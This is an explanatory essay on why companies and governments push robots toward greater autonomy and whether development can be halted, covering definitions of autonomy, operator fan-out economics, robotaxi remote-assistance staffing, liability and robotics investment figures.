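# Commercial and governmental pressure for more autonomous robots, and whether their development can be halted

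## What robot autonomy is and who first asked whether it could be stopped

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves or changes something in them. Robots weld car bodies, carry shelves through warehouses, drive taxis and drop explosives on trenches. Over the past two decades, engineers have given them more of the decisions that human operators used to make. Companies save on wages, armed forces keep soldiers out of danger, and investors and governments fund both uses. Some engineers, philosophers and states have responded that this work should halt. A halt here means any deliberate stop, temporary or permanent, to research, sale, expansion or use. Whether a halt is possible, and whether its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, depends first on exactly what would stop.

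Experts do not agree on which machines count as robots. In Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026), a robot is any engineered physical thing that senses itself or the world and has physical effects on it, and the examples include surgical instruments that a surgeon controls from a console. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a narrower definition. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) requires "a degree of autonomy", and a draft revision, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), classes a remotely operated manipulator as a "robotic device" rather than a robot. A proposal from a Washington think tank, Foundation for American Innovation's *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026), excludes driverless cars and drones because the think tank expects separate rules for them. A ban on "robots" under that definition would miss both kinds of machine that people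 have actually tried to halt. The broad Stanford definition is safer, since a machine that a person steers today may run alone after a software update.

An automated machine carries out a task that somebody has laid down step by step, as a welding arm does when it repeats one path all day. An autonomous machine chooses between actions according to what it senses. Some engineers instead measure autonomy by how long a machine can run before it has to check back with a person. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) reject this measure in *Autonomous Military Robotics* because it would give a landmine infinite autonomy. A landmine makes no choices, and the risk they care about comes from choices that nobody foresaw.

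### Two ways for a robot to become more autonomous

Autonomy is the range of decisions a robot makes without a human and the range of conditions in which it makes them. The two ranges can grow separately. For example, the owner of a cart that fetches shelves in a warehouse might upgrade it three times.

| Step | What a person decides | What the robot decides | Where it may run without a person |
|---|---|---|---|
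| 1. Remote control | Every movement | Nothing | Nowhere |
| 2. Marked route | Route, load and timing | When to stop for an obstacle | Aisles with markers on the floor |
| 3. Own route | What to fetch and where to bring it | The path, and the way round obstacles | The whole mapped hall |
| 4. Own tasks | The goal, such as having all orders packed by six | Which shelf to fetch next, and when to recharge | The whole mapped hall |

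The last column is the robot's operating domain, meaning the places, conditions and tasks for which it has approval to act without a human. Between steps 3 and 4, the cart makes more decisions but its operating domain stays the same. Suppose instead that the owner keeps the cart at step 3, where it has worked at night in an empty hall, but lets it run by day among staff, and then in the yard in the rain between reversing lorries. The cart still chooses only its path, but its operating domain has grown, and so has the number of situations that nobody has tested.

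The standards body ISO suggests judging a robot's degree of autonomy "for a particular application", by the quality of its decisions and its independence from people. This measure captures the move from step 3 to step 4 but not the move from the hall to the yard, because it holds the setting fixed.

A robot may also need permission to act on a decision it has made. With a human in the loop, the cart at step 4 sends its plan to a supervisor and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it goes ahead while the supervisor watches and can step in. One person can supervise many robots this way, but only if problems develop slowly enough for a person to notice and react. Lin and colleagues cite the 2003 blackout in the eastern United States and Canada, when one fallen tree set off a chain of computer-initiated shutdowns that left operators practically no time to intervene.

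The engineering society SAE International grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 3 the car drives, but a person in the seat must take over when the system signals. At Level 4 nobody has to take over within the conditions the system is designed for, because the car can bring itself to a safe stop if something fails. Level 5 would remove the limits on those conditions. A shuttle on a two-kilometre campus loop and a taxi fleet that covers a city can both be Level 4, so the level alone is very little guide to the range of conditions a car can handle.

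Engineers used to write a robot's decisions as rules, such as stopping if the scanner detects an object closer than one metre. Anyone who reads that rule knows what the robot should do at ninety centimetres. A learned policy comes from training on data. In one common method, people steer the robot through a task by remote control many times, and a training program adjusts millions of numbers in a neural network until its output matches the recorded movements. No single number represents "stop at one metre", so engineers find out what the robot does at ninety centimetres largely by testing it. GESDA's *Robotics and Embodied Intelligence*, an overview from a Geneva science foundation, describes such models replacing software that engineers built module by module, and warns that their decisions are hard to decipher. The recordings are also scarce. According to Stanford Emerging Technology Review,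 the largest robot collections hold about a million episodes, each covering one attempt at one task, while a large language model trains on trillions of fragments of text.

Lin and colleagues argued that learning necessarily makes a robot less predictable, because if engineers could foresee what it would learn, they would simply program it. The argument is weaker than it seems, because an engineer who can't write down how to fold a towel may still have good reason to say that a trained arm will fold it, and that an arm bolted to a bench cannot hurt anyone in the next room. Written rules don't guarantee predictability either, since, as Lin and colleagues also point out, teams write programs of millions of lines that no single member knows in full.

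### Joy's essay and the naval report

Fear of robots is as old as the word, which comes from Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, in which factory-made workers rebel. The question of whether people could decide not to build such machines reached a wide public in April 2000, when the magazine *Wired* published *Why the future doesn’t need us* by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) argued that robots, engineered organisms and molecule-sized machines, unlike bombs, might copy themselves, so that one accident or one malicious group could do unlimited damage. He dismissed technical shields and flight into space as solutions. The only alternative he saw was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

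Joy thought intelligent robots would be possible by 2030, and that self-copying robots would then be only a small step away. Warehouse carts and driverless taxis do not copy themselves, so that part of the essay has little bearing on the robots now in use. His account of why development is hard to stop is more relevant today. He argued that governments had developed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons largely in their own laboratories, whereas robotics was being developed by competing companies that had nothing to gain from publicising the dangers. He also argued that work acquires momentum, as it did when the physicists of the Manhattan Project, who had started for fear of a German bomb, carried on after Germany surrendered.

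Joy also reasoned that the harder it is to tell forbidden work from permitted work, the harder it is to verify that anyone has stopped. In 1945 inspectors could have distinguished civil from military nuclear work reasonably well, and they could have detected bomb tests by their radioactivity. Robotics leaves no such trace, and much the same cameras, motors and route-planning software can serve a drone that carries parcels and a drone that carries explosives.

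Joy's main reason for hope was that the United States had given up biological weapons without waiting for other countries, and that treaties on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) followed. The precedent is weaker than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then ran a large secret weapons programme, and the treaty still has no inspectorate. It shows that a state can stop by itself, but not that its rivals will follow. In May 2000, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply on the website Extropy.org, dismissed Joy's thoughts on relinquishment as unrealistic.

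Eight years later the question came up in a drier report by Lin, Bekey and Abney, two philosophers and a roboticist in California. The US Office of Naval Research paid for the report, and the three stated that they wanted to guide research on autonomous military robots without encumbering it. Their section on market forces names seven. Three push robots into service: their usefulness to the forces, deadlines set by Congress (a third of deep-strike aircraft were to be unmanned by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015), and the hope that machines would commit fewer war crimes than soldiers do. The other four are reasons for caution: failures of military robots, failures of civilian computer systems, growing complexity, and a public raised on films about murderous machines. Lin, Bekey and Abney included these four because they were also making a case for robot ethics, so only the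 first three are pressure to build.

Lin and colleagues concluded that development could not be halted, at least for the time being. Many nations were already working on robots, so a ban by one of them would do little except handicap that nation. Joy's argument about biological weapons also starts from the fact that rivals can copy the technology, but he saw this as a reason to stop, since a country that develops an easily copied weapon ends up arming its enemies. Lin and colleagues also expected robots to spread, perhaps through captured samples, and still concluded that the rush to build them was "understandable and irresistible, at least in today's world". The two positions differ on whether rivals need the leader's work to catch up. A country that stops alone slows everyone if rivals depend on its work, but slows only itself if they can catch up without it.

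The naval report also rejected a research moratorium, a halt meant to last until a stated condition is met. Its authors judged most of the dangers too distant to justify one and thought ethicists could study them while engineers carried on. This is hard to reconcile with what they call the first-generation problem, which is that nobody will know exactly which mistakes autonomous robots make until the robots have made them. Study alongside development cannot find such mistakes in advance, and they concede that testing will not find them all either. Instead of halting development, they proposed restricting the operating domain by confining armed robots at first to a "kill box", an area from which civilians have presumably fled.

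### What drives autonomy upward, and how much of it applies to robots

Lin and colleagues wrote with one customer in mind. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) gives a broader list of five drivers behind agentic systems: economic gain, military gain, scientific curiosity and prestige, a lack of regulatory barriers, and agency that emerges without anyone planning it. The paper defines agentic systems as ones that pursue a goal without instructions on how to reach it, act without a human in between, and plan far ahead. Autonomy is close to only the second of these, and Chan and colleagues note that many factory robots are highly autonomous without being agents. Most of their examples are software, such as programs that cool data centres or recommend videos, so each driver needs checking before it is applied to robots.

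More agentic systems are economically attractive because they need less human labour and may find solutions that no person would have thought of, as AlphaGo did with a baffling move against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Robots can save labour in the same way, although the owner has to buy a body as well as a program. Humanoid robots sold for as much as $200,000 on average in 2024, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. Searching freely for surprising solutions is less practical for robots, because a robot that experiments on a real loading dock breaks things, whereas a Go program can lose a million practice games without doing any damage.

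Military gain is at least as strong a motive for developing robots as for developing software, if only because jamming can cut the radio link to an operator and leave a remotely driven machine useless. Curiosity and prestige are motives too, though Chan and colleagues rely mainly on remarks by famous AI researchers as evidence and do not measure how much research would continue without the money.

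Of the factors driving autonomy, the lack of regulation applies least to robots. In 2023 Chan and colleagues described the development of agentic systems as effectively unregulated. The European Union's AI Act was still a proposal then, and the Union adopted it the following year. Physical machines, however, were never unregulated in this way. Car makers, aircraft operators and medical device manufacturers worked under safety law long before anyone added a neural network, and driverless taxis needed a permit before they could charge for rides in San Francisco. A cart on private premises faces fewer legal barriers than a taxi, but an authority with the power to refuse permission often already exists.

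Emergent agency could expand the kinds of decision a robot makes, but not its operating domain. Language models have picked up abilities, such as reasoning in steps, that their designers did not build in one by one. A robot that runs on a similar model could likewise begin to make kinds of decision that nobody assigned to it, but a cart with a hand-written route planner could not. Somebody has to expand the operating domain, for example by unlocking the gate and letting the cart into the yard.

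Chan and colleagues address the objection that a list of drivers can make the outcome look settled. They reply that a person can campaign to ban particular uses while working to reduce the harm in case the campaign fails. Incentives make a development more likely, but how much more likely has to be assessed case by case.

So anyone judging a proposed halt has to establish three things. The first is how strong the pressure is: who would lose what if the cart stayed at step 3, and whether real customers or only hopeful investors want step 4. The second is how much harder wider autonomy makes it to predict what the robot will do in a given situation. If the difference is small, a halt has little benefit. The third is who could enforce a halt, and Joy's point about checking suggests that the answer will differ for the two kinds of autonomy. An inspector can see from the pavement whether a robot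 is out on the street, but she needs the software to learn which decisions its owner has handed over, and the owner can change the software overnight.

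## Working out what a company gains by removing the human operator

A company that pays an operator $30 an hour to run one robot can save at most $30 an hour by handing the robot's decisions to software. Many companies have already made most of that saving, so the pressure to go further depends on how much is left. Calculating the remainder requires the robot's fan-out, the number of robots that one operator can look after at once.

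### The fan-out formula

In 2003 two computer scientists in Utah showed how to estimate fan-out with little more than a stopwatch. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used the term neglect time for how long a robot keeps working acceptably after a person stops paying attention to it. Interaction time, in its simplest form, is how long the person then needs to set it going again. A warehouse cart that runs for 57 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help takes up a twentieth of an operator's hour, so one operator can look after 20 carts. In general:

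robots per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The table keeps each intervention at 3 minutes and the operator's wage at $30 an hour.

| Minutes the robot works unaided | Robots per operator | Labour cost per robot-hour | Saved since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $30.00 | – |
| 3 | 2 | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| 12 | 5 | $6.00 | $9.00 |
| 27 | 10 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| 57 | 20 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
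| 117 | 40 | $0.75 | $0.75 |

Assigning 20 robots to one operator cuts the wage cost per robot by 95%. To save another 75 cents per robot-hour by assigning 40, engineers have to roughly double the time each robot runs unaided, from 57 to 117 minutes. A rule requiring one operator per robot would therefore cost the company $28.50 per robot-hour compared with 20 robots per operator, while a rule capping it at 20 would cost it 75 cents compared with 40.

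A company can also raise fan-out without making the robots more autonomous, by helping the operator solve problems faster. If a better screen cuts the time per problem from 3 minutes to 90 seconds, one person can manage 39 carts, even though each cart still runs for only 57 minutes before needing help. Olsen and Goodrich recommended this approach for anyone working with robots whose abilities are fixed.

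They also found that neglect time depends on the setting as well as the robot. In their example, a simple robot drives in a straight line until it meets a tree or a rock, so it stops sooner when there are more obstacles per acre. The same applies to the cart when its owner sends it from the hall into the yard. If it needs help every 12 minutes among the lorries, fan-out falls from 20 to 5 and labour rises from $1.50 to $6 per robot-hour. A wider operating domain raises the company's labour costs at first, and the engineers then come under pressure to bring them back down.

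Interaction time has to include all the time a person spends helping a robot, such as the time spent walking to a stuck cart in a warehouse. If the walk takes 6 minutes and the repair takes 3, the interaction time is 9 minutes and one person can look after about seven carts.

### Why the real number is lower

Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues pointed out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (2010) that the formula describes ideal conditions, in which the operator switches from robot to robot in sequence and false alarms don't count. In practice, requests for help overlap. Suppose the 20 carts need help at random moments, and the interventions last 3 minutes on average but vary. The standard queueing model for one repairer and several machines then gives an average wait of about 9 minutes, and each cart works 82% of the time instead of the 95% that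 the formula predicts. With 10 carts per operator, the wait falls to about 2 minutes and the carts work 92% of the time. The smaller group costs $1.50 more per cart-hour in wages, but if a working cart earns $20 an hour, the extra working time brings in about $1.90, so this company would do better with 10 carts per operator than with 20.

A large remote team can even out random peaks in requests by sharing the work, but not a peak with a single cause. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, later explained that so many of its cars had sent confirmation requests at once that the requests piled up and some cars waited in the road. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and takes cars out of service if the staff cannot keep up.

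Each intervention also takes longer as the group grows, because the operator has to work out which robot needs help most and then understand a situation she has not been following. Olsen and Goodrich thought this second task, which they called context acquisition, was probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were.

In experiments, that limit was well below the numbers that robotaxi companies report. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the equation with people who sent simulated robots to search an area. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, although some other tasks have no plateau. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on military swarms, cites earlier work in which one operator commanded eight to twelve robots, and notes that giving one command to a whole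 group can raise that number.

In a simulated search for disaster victims, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out (the number of robots one operator can control) of 1.66 for robots that could not plan their own actions and 2.30 for robots that could. If an operator costs $30 an hour, that increase cuts labour from about $18 to $13 per robot-hour. The saving is several times what a fleet gains by going from 20 robots per operator to 40.

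Sharing an operator can also make robots perform somewhat worse. *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) reports an experiment in which people guided robots that had to push objects aside to reach a target. Guiding four robots at once cut the operator's time for 20 scenes from a maximum of 100 minutes to 25, but the robots took slightly longer to plan and succeeded less often.

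### What the fleets report

The best recent evidence comes from a US Senate inquiry. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff worked. The driverless truck company Aurora (2026), May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox all replied. Waymo gave the clearest numbers, which also appear in its *Advice, not control* (2026). It has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. The number of cars in use per agent is lower whenever some of the fleet is parked.

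*40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), an article in the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen, cites figures for two Chinese competitors. WeRide reported 40 cars per operator for 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, and Pony.ai has 20. General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, which GM stopped funding in 2024, told CNBC in November 2023 that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.

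| Service | Cars per remote operator | Labour per car-hour at $30 |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | 15–20 | $1.50–$2.00 |
| Pony.ai | 20 | $1.50 |
| WeRide, 2025 | 40 | $0.75 |
| WeRide in Saudi Arabia | 3 | $10.00 |
| Waymo, February 2026 | 43 at most | $0.70 |

Regulators can limit the number of cars per remote operator, whatever the cars can do. According to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, Chinese authorities long required roughly one remote operator for every three cars, partly because they feared unrest among taxi drivers, and have since loosened the rule. The transport ministry's 2023 guidelines set that ratio for driverless taxis in general, including those of Apollo Go, run by the internet company Baidu. Under such a rule, a company saves nothing on remote operators by making its cars need help less often.

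All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars request help from remote agents, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on the inquiry from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, but said that requests per mile had fallen materially and that its cars resolve most requests before an agent answers.

Human Progress treats the 70 agents as proof that Waymo's cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. The cars do drive without help nearly all the time, since 43 cars share each agent and so get at most 84 seconds of attention per hour on average. But the ratio is also consistent with frequent requests for help. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, which is 340 miles for each hour an agent works. If an interaction takes 20 seconds and agents are busy half the time, the cars receive help about every 4 miles. Cruise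 admitted to one request every 4 to 5 miles, which many people took as a sign of failure. Waymo's cars may need help far less often than this, but the staffing figures can't show whether they do.

Cruise is also the only company whose figures can be used to check the formula. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote in 2023 that its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time. By the formula, one assistant could have covered 25 to 50 cars. Cruise had one for every 15 to 20, so it was keeping roughly half of its assistants' time in reserve. Vogt added that the rate was already so low that reducing it further would save little money, which is consistent with the table of savings.

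A company can also hire cheaper operators abroad. Half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. In 2019 the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported that the delivery company Kiwibot paid people in Colombia less than $2 an hour to guide up to three pavement robots each, sending a new instruction every 5 to 10 seconds. With three robots per operator, that is about 67 cents per robot-hour, slightly less than the 75 cents for a $30-an-hour operator with 40 robots, even though the Kiwibots had very little autonomy. Where the law and network delay allow operators to work from abroad, saving on wages is by itself a weak reason to develop a more autonomous robot.

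### What drives companies past the first savings

At $30 an hour, Waymo's remote agents would cost the company about 88 cents per ride. Doubling the number of cars per agent would save 44 cents a ride, which is hardly enough to explain the effort that goes into further autonomy. The larger gains come from making each robot do more work.

Working hours matter most where the machine is expensive. If a $200,000 humanoid robot lasts five years and works a single shift of 2,000 hours a year, its purchase price comes to $20 per hour of work. With three shifts, that falls to $6.67. The saving of $13.33 per hour is almost 18 times what the owner gains by going from 20 to 40 robots per operator. But to run three shifts, the robot must work at night without help, when there may be nobody in the building to pick it up if it falls.

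A taxi company earns more if its cars can accept more of the trips people want. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo gave 1.5 million rides in California in September 2026, its best month in the state, but that its cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. A car allowed on every road is more likely to find its next customer nearby, although expanding into suburbs with few customers could increase the share of empty miles.

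Fan-out can mislead on its own because a company can raise it by slowing its robots down. Olsen and Goodrich noted that a slower robot has a longer neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A cart at half speed needs help half as often but also fetches half as many shelves, so the right measure is cost per shelf or per ride.

The small cost of remote agents becomes a hiring problem as a fleet grows. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, puts Waymo's fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 cars. A fleet five times that size would need around 500 agents on duty at the old ratio, and perhaps 2,500 employees to cover those positions day and night. Motional trains its remote staff for about 60 days. A company that doubles the number of cars per agent needs half as many recruits and may be able to open in a new city sooner.

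Companies can also use records of remote help to reduce the need for it. Motional told Senator Markey that the routes its staff review can become training data. In 2022, about 90% of its remote sessions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. After the cars got better at changing lanes and avoiding things, that share fell to about 6%. A company that records its interventions can therefore keep extending autonomy at low cost, even when the next doubling saves only cents.

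### Who has shown a profit per vehicle

A vehicle makes a profit when its fares exceed the cost of running it, including energy, cleaning, insurance, remote help and wear. The company can still lose money, because it also has to pay for research and its head office.

Pony.ai announced in November 2025 that its newest cars had broken even by this measure across Guangzhou. The company as a whole still had an operating loss of $68.7 million in the third quarter of 2026, when its robotaxi services took in $17.8 million, according to wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz*. The robotaxi revenue comes to about $70 per day for each of the 2,768 cars it had at the end of September.

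FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) claims that each Apollo Go car in Wuhan makes a profit, with up to 20 rides on a peak day, but gives no accounts to support this. It also reports that a system failure stranded cars across the city on 31 March 2026, after which the service stopped for about four months and reopened only in outer districts. Profits on normal days need to be large to make up for that many months without fares.

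Waymo has not shown a profit per vehicle. Elektroniktidningen reports that Waymo is losing money and that WeRide lost $231 million in 2025, and concludes that no robotaxi business is profitable yet. Investors are covering the losses for now.

Calculations that leave out research can overstate what a company saves by using a robot. Olsen and Goodrich observed that a machine may run for hours without an operator only because engineers keep rewriting its program, and they counted that work as a form of interaction. Having one operator for every forty cars saves less labor if the cars also need hundreds of programmers. In a fleet of 100,000 cars, the programming cost per car could be small, which gives a company with high development costs another reason to expand.

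### Why partial autonomy leads to more autonomy

A taxi with a safety driver on board has a fan-out of one, whether the driver acts every minute or once a year. The company pays for sensors and software on top of the driver's full wage, and begins to save only when it removes the driver. The smooth curve in the table applies to remote operators, while the saving from removing an onboard operator comes all at once.

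The minder also becomes less useful as the machine improves. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave people to watch for rare faults and take over when one occurs. People cannot concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Their manual skill fades without practice, and when they have to take over, the situation is likely to be abnormal and require more skill than usual.

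In 2012 Google lent employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways, on condition that they keep watching the road. John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, told Reuters in 2017 that Google's video recordings had shown people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 miles an hour. Google dropped the driver-supervised system and set out to build a car that would need no help from the person inside. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking away from the road.

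These failures are a good reason not to ask a person to watch a nearly perfect machine, but not necessarily a reason to remove the person. A carmaker can instead have the human drive while software, which doesn't get bored, monitors the road and brakes in an emergency. That design prevents some crashes but saves no wages, so a taxi company has little interest in it.

Remote assistance spares agents from monitoring a car for long periods, because the car contacts them when it needs help. But the agent who responds hasn't seen what happened beforehand. All seven companies assured Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office's report cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an agent had given the car wrong information.

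Remote staff can also lose track of what their robots are doing. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) studied this problem with 28 participants and eight real robots, and suggested that operators may work better if their duties overlap. Overlapping duties take up paid staff time, as do breaks. May Mobility gives its remote staff ten minutes off for every 75 they work, while Aurora's work 12-hour shifts with breaks.

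### What holds companies back

A company gains from more autonomy only if the savings exceed the cost of any extra accidents. For a fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 12 hours a day, going from 20 to 40 cars per operator saves 75 cents per car-hour, or just under $10 million a year. One extra accident costing $10 million would cancel that year's saving. The figure is realistic, since Cruise reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to a pedestrian whom one of its cars had dragged. Liability deters companies much less from the first step, from one car per operator to 20, because that step saves the same fleet about $375 million a year.

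Liability also moves to the manufacturer when nobody is driving. FintecDaily reports that a draft Chinese traffic law, which had its first reading in August 2026, would hold the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic offences committed while the automated system is on. A company that blamed something else would have to prove it. The same month, Apollo Go added a warning to its terms of service that passengers accept the risks of network faults, hacking and power failures by ordering a ride.

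Insurance can raise or lower what a company gains by removing the operator. Premiums for Pony.ai's newest cars fell by 19%, and its managers said driving data had convinced insurers that the cars were less risky than human drivers, according to finanzen.at's *Pony AI* (2026). Waymo claims that over 127 million miles its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. Such records can lower premiums for autonomy a company has already tested, but they are weaker evidence about roads and weather where the cars have not yet driven, so a cautious insurer would charge more for a wider operating domain.

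A recall is cheap when the remedy is a software update, as it was in December 2025, when Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars over their behaviour near school buses. Losing permission to operate costs more, because a company that has bought cars and hired staff for a wide operating domain has to keep paying for them when the domain shrinks. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the state took Waymo's cars off its freeways on 17 November 2026 after incidents at construction sites.

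The cost of extra hardware also limits the gain. A robot that nobody watches may need spare sensors, a second computer and backup brakes. Over a life of 20,000 working hours, going from 20 to 40 robots per operator saves $15,000 per robot. If the extra parts cost more than that, the company should stay at 20. Going from one robot per operator to 20 saves up to $570,000 per robot over the same period, which is enough to pay for almost any sensor.

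Some customers will also pay for a less autonomous machine. If a stopped cart leaves ten packers idle at $25 an hour each, one extra hour-long stoppage every 333 cart-hours cancels the savings from moving from 20 to 40 carts per operator. The warehouse manager then has a good reason to keep the cart at step 3, where it finds its own route but a person still decides what it fetches, until the supplier can show that a cart at step 4 stops the line no more often.

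## Telling customer demand from demand created by investors and governments

A warehouse that buys ten robotic carts, runs them for a year and then orders fifty more has found that they save money. A city that buys ten carts to persuade their maker to build a factory there may not care how well they work. The maker's accounts and counts of robots sold don't distinguish between these purchases, but a halt would affect the two buyers differently. The warehouse would lose output every day and fight to get its carts back, while the city could end its purchases by changing a policy.

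### Four tests for a sale

Repeat orders are the simplest evidence that a robot is useful. A first purchase is usually a trial, so the evidence comes from orders placed after the buyer has run the robots long enough to know what they cost to repair. A single large contract delivered in stages can look like repeat orders, although the buyer decided only once.

The customer should also be independent, with no stake in the robot maker, no money from it and no official target for buying robots. The carmaker Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, which builds the humanoid robot Atlas. Atlas robots at a Hyundai plant are therefore weaker evidence of demand than Atlas robots at a rival carmaker's plant would be.

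One way to test whether a sale depends on subsidy is to calculate whether the purchase makes financial sense at full price. *Embodied AI*, a report by the Berlin-based China think tank MERICS, cites an estimate by the broker Guotai Securities that a humanoid becomes worth buying at 160,000 yuan. The estimate assumes that the robot replaces a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year and that the buyer wants the money back in two years. Chinese humanoids cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average. Even a 30% subsidy would only reduce the lower figure to 210,000 yuan, which is still above the estimate. The founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, says that humanoids in factories are only half as efficient as people. At that rate, a 300,000-yuan robot working a single shift saves 40,000 yuan a year and takes seven and a half years to pay for itself. A factory that buys one today probably wants something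 other than cheaper labour, such as experience or publicity.

The last test is how many hours the robots work without anyone controlling them or stepping in to help. Makers rarely publish this figure, and videos are a poor substitute. According to MERICS, the humanoids that dance and kickbox in company videos are mostly following a prewritten program or the movements of a remote operator.

A sale can pass some of these tests and still be weak evidence that the robots do useful work. A university, for example, may order robots every year with its own money and never put them to work.

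Strong customer demand can also exist when few investors are interested. Kiva Systems made carts that carried shelves to warehouse workers. According to *AI狂潮下一个风口来了！* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance site 金融界, Bain Capital Ventures invested in Kiva in 2004 and had to keep funding it because few others would. In 2012 Amazon bought the company for $775 million and used the carts across its own warehouses.

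### What the investment figures measure

Investors are now much more willing to fund robotics companies, which raised $33.4 billion in venture capital in the first half of 2026, compared with $28.7 billion in all of 2025. 金融界 attributes both figures to the data company PitchBook. PitchBook's earlier *Q4 2025 Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends* put the 2025 total at about $27.6 billion across 1,009 deals, so PitchBook probably added late deals or reclassified some companies afterwards. By either total, companies raised money more than twice as fast in the first half of 2026 as in 2025.

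PitchBook's category covers farm machines, medical robots, defence and software. Two of the largest rounds that 金融界 lists went to the weapons maker Anduril ($5 billion) and Saronic, which builds crewless ships ($1.75 billion). If PitchBook counted both in full, they make up a fifth of the half-year total. Their investors expect them to sell to armed forces rather than factories.

The research firm iiMedia counted 109.2 billion yuan ($16.4 billion) of investment in Chinese "embodied AI" (AI that controls a physical machine) in the same six months. City News Service's *Robotic Dreams Get Too Expensive for Investors* reports that this covered 172 deals. The total is half of PitchBook's world figure, but the two firms may define the sector and a deal differently, so the comparison is not a reliable measure of China's share.

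Venture capitalists invest in the expectation of future customers, but their money also creates demand now, because a start-up that raises money to write robot software has to buy robots to test it on. The Star's *Does China have a robot bubble?* (2025) reports that American AI laboratories, universities and start-ups had been buying humanoids from the Chinese maker Unitree for this purpose. These are real sales to independent buyers, but the start-ups' purchases would stop if investors stopped funding them.

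Some of the money has gone to companies with paying customers. Skild AI, which makes control software for many kinds of robot, claims recurring revenue of $100 million a year from more than 60 customers. Figure AI, an American humanoid maker, is valued at $39 billion but has placed its robots in only a few factory trials. The Next Web (2026) quotes Elon Musk as saying that Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, was "not in usage in a material way."

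### Unitree's accounts and its share price

Unitree, a Hangzhou company that makes humanoid and four-legged robots, is the easiest humanoid maker to assess because it had to publish its accounts before listing in Shanghai in August 2026. The accounts show a profitable business, with 2025 revenue of 1.7 billion yuan, an adjusted profit of 590 million yuan and a gross margin of 60%, according to Global Times' *Shanghai Stock Exchange to review Unitree Robotics IPO on June 1* (2026).

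The evidence from the share price is much less settled. Outlook Business and City News Service report the prices below, and the last two columns are calculated from those prices.

| 2026 | Price per share (yuan) | Value of the company (billion yuan) | Multiple of 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue price, August | 150.80 | 61 | 36 |
| First-day high | 1,100 | 445 | 262 |
| First-day close | 845 | 342 | 201 |
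| Low in mid-October | 404 | 163 | 96 |
| 6 November | 656.62 | 266 | 156 |

Part of the first-day jump came from the low issue price. Chinese regulators tend to keep issue prices low to protect investors, which makes such jumps common (Fortune, 2026). But changes in robot sales cannot explain why the company lost almost two thirds of its value in two months and then regained more than a third of the loss.

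These swings in the share price didn't take cash from Unitree. The company raised about 6.1 billion yuan at the issue price, and people who bought at 1,100 yuan lost their money to other shareholders. Unitree had planned to raise only 4.2 billion. Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026) says 2.02 billion of that was for research on the AI models that control robots. Even if investors were wrong about the price, they may still have paid for years of work on autonomy.

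Most of Unitree's customers are not buying robots as labour. In its prospectus, Unitree (2026) lists universities, research institutions, technology companies and developers as users of its robots. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* reports that universities and research institutions are the main buyers of the humanoids. Outlook Business cites a *Wall Street Journal* finding that industrial uses brought in less than 10% of revenue in 2025.

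Many of these customers are at least independent of Chinese policy. Sales abroad made up 43.65% of main-business revenue, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). It is less clear whether they will keep buying. Unitree's revenue more than quadrupled in 2025, but the company forecast growth of only 36 to 45% for the first half of 2026. The slowdown may mean that laboratories have bought what they needed, although growth usually slows as a company gets larger.

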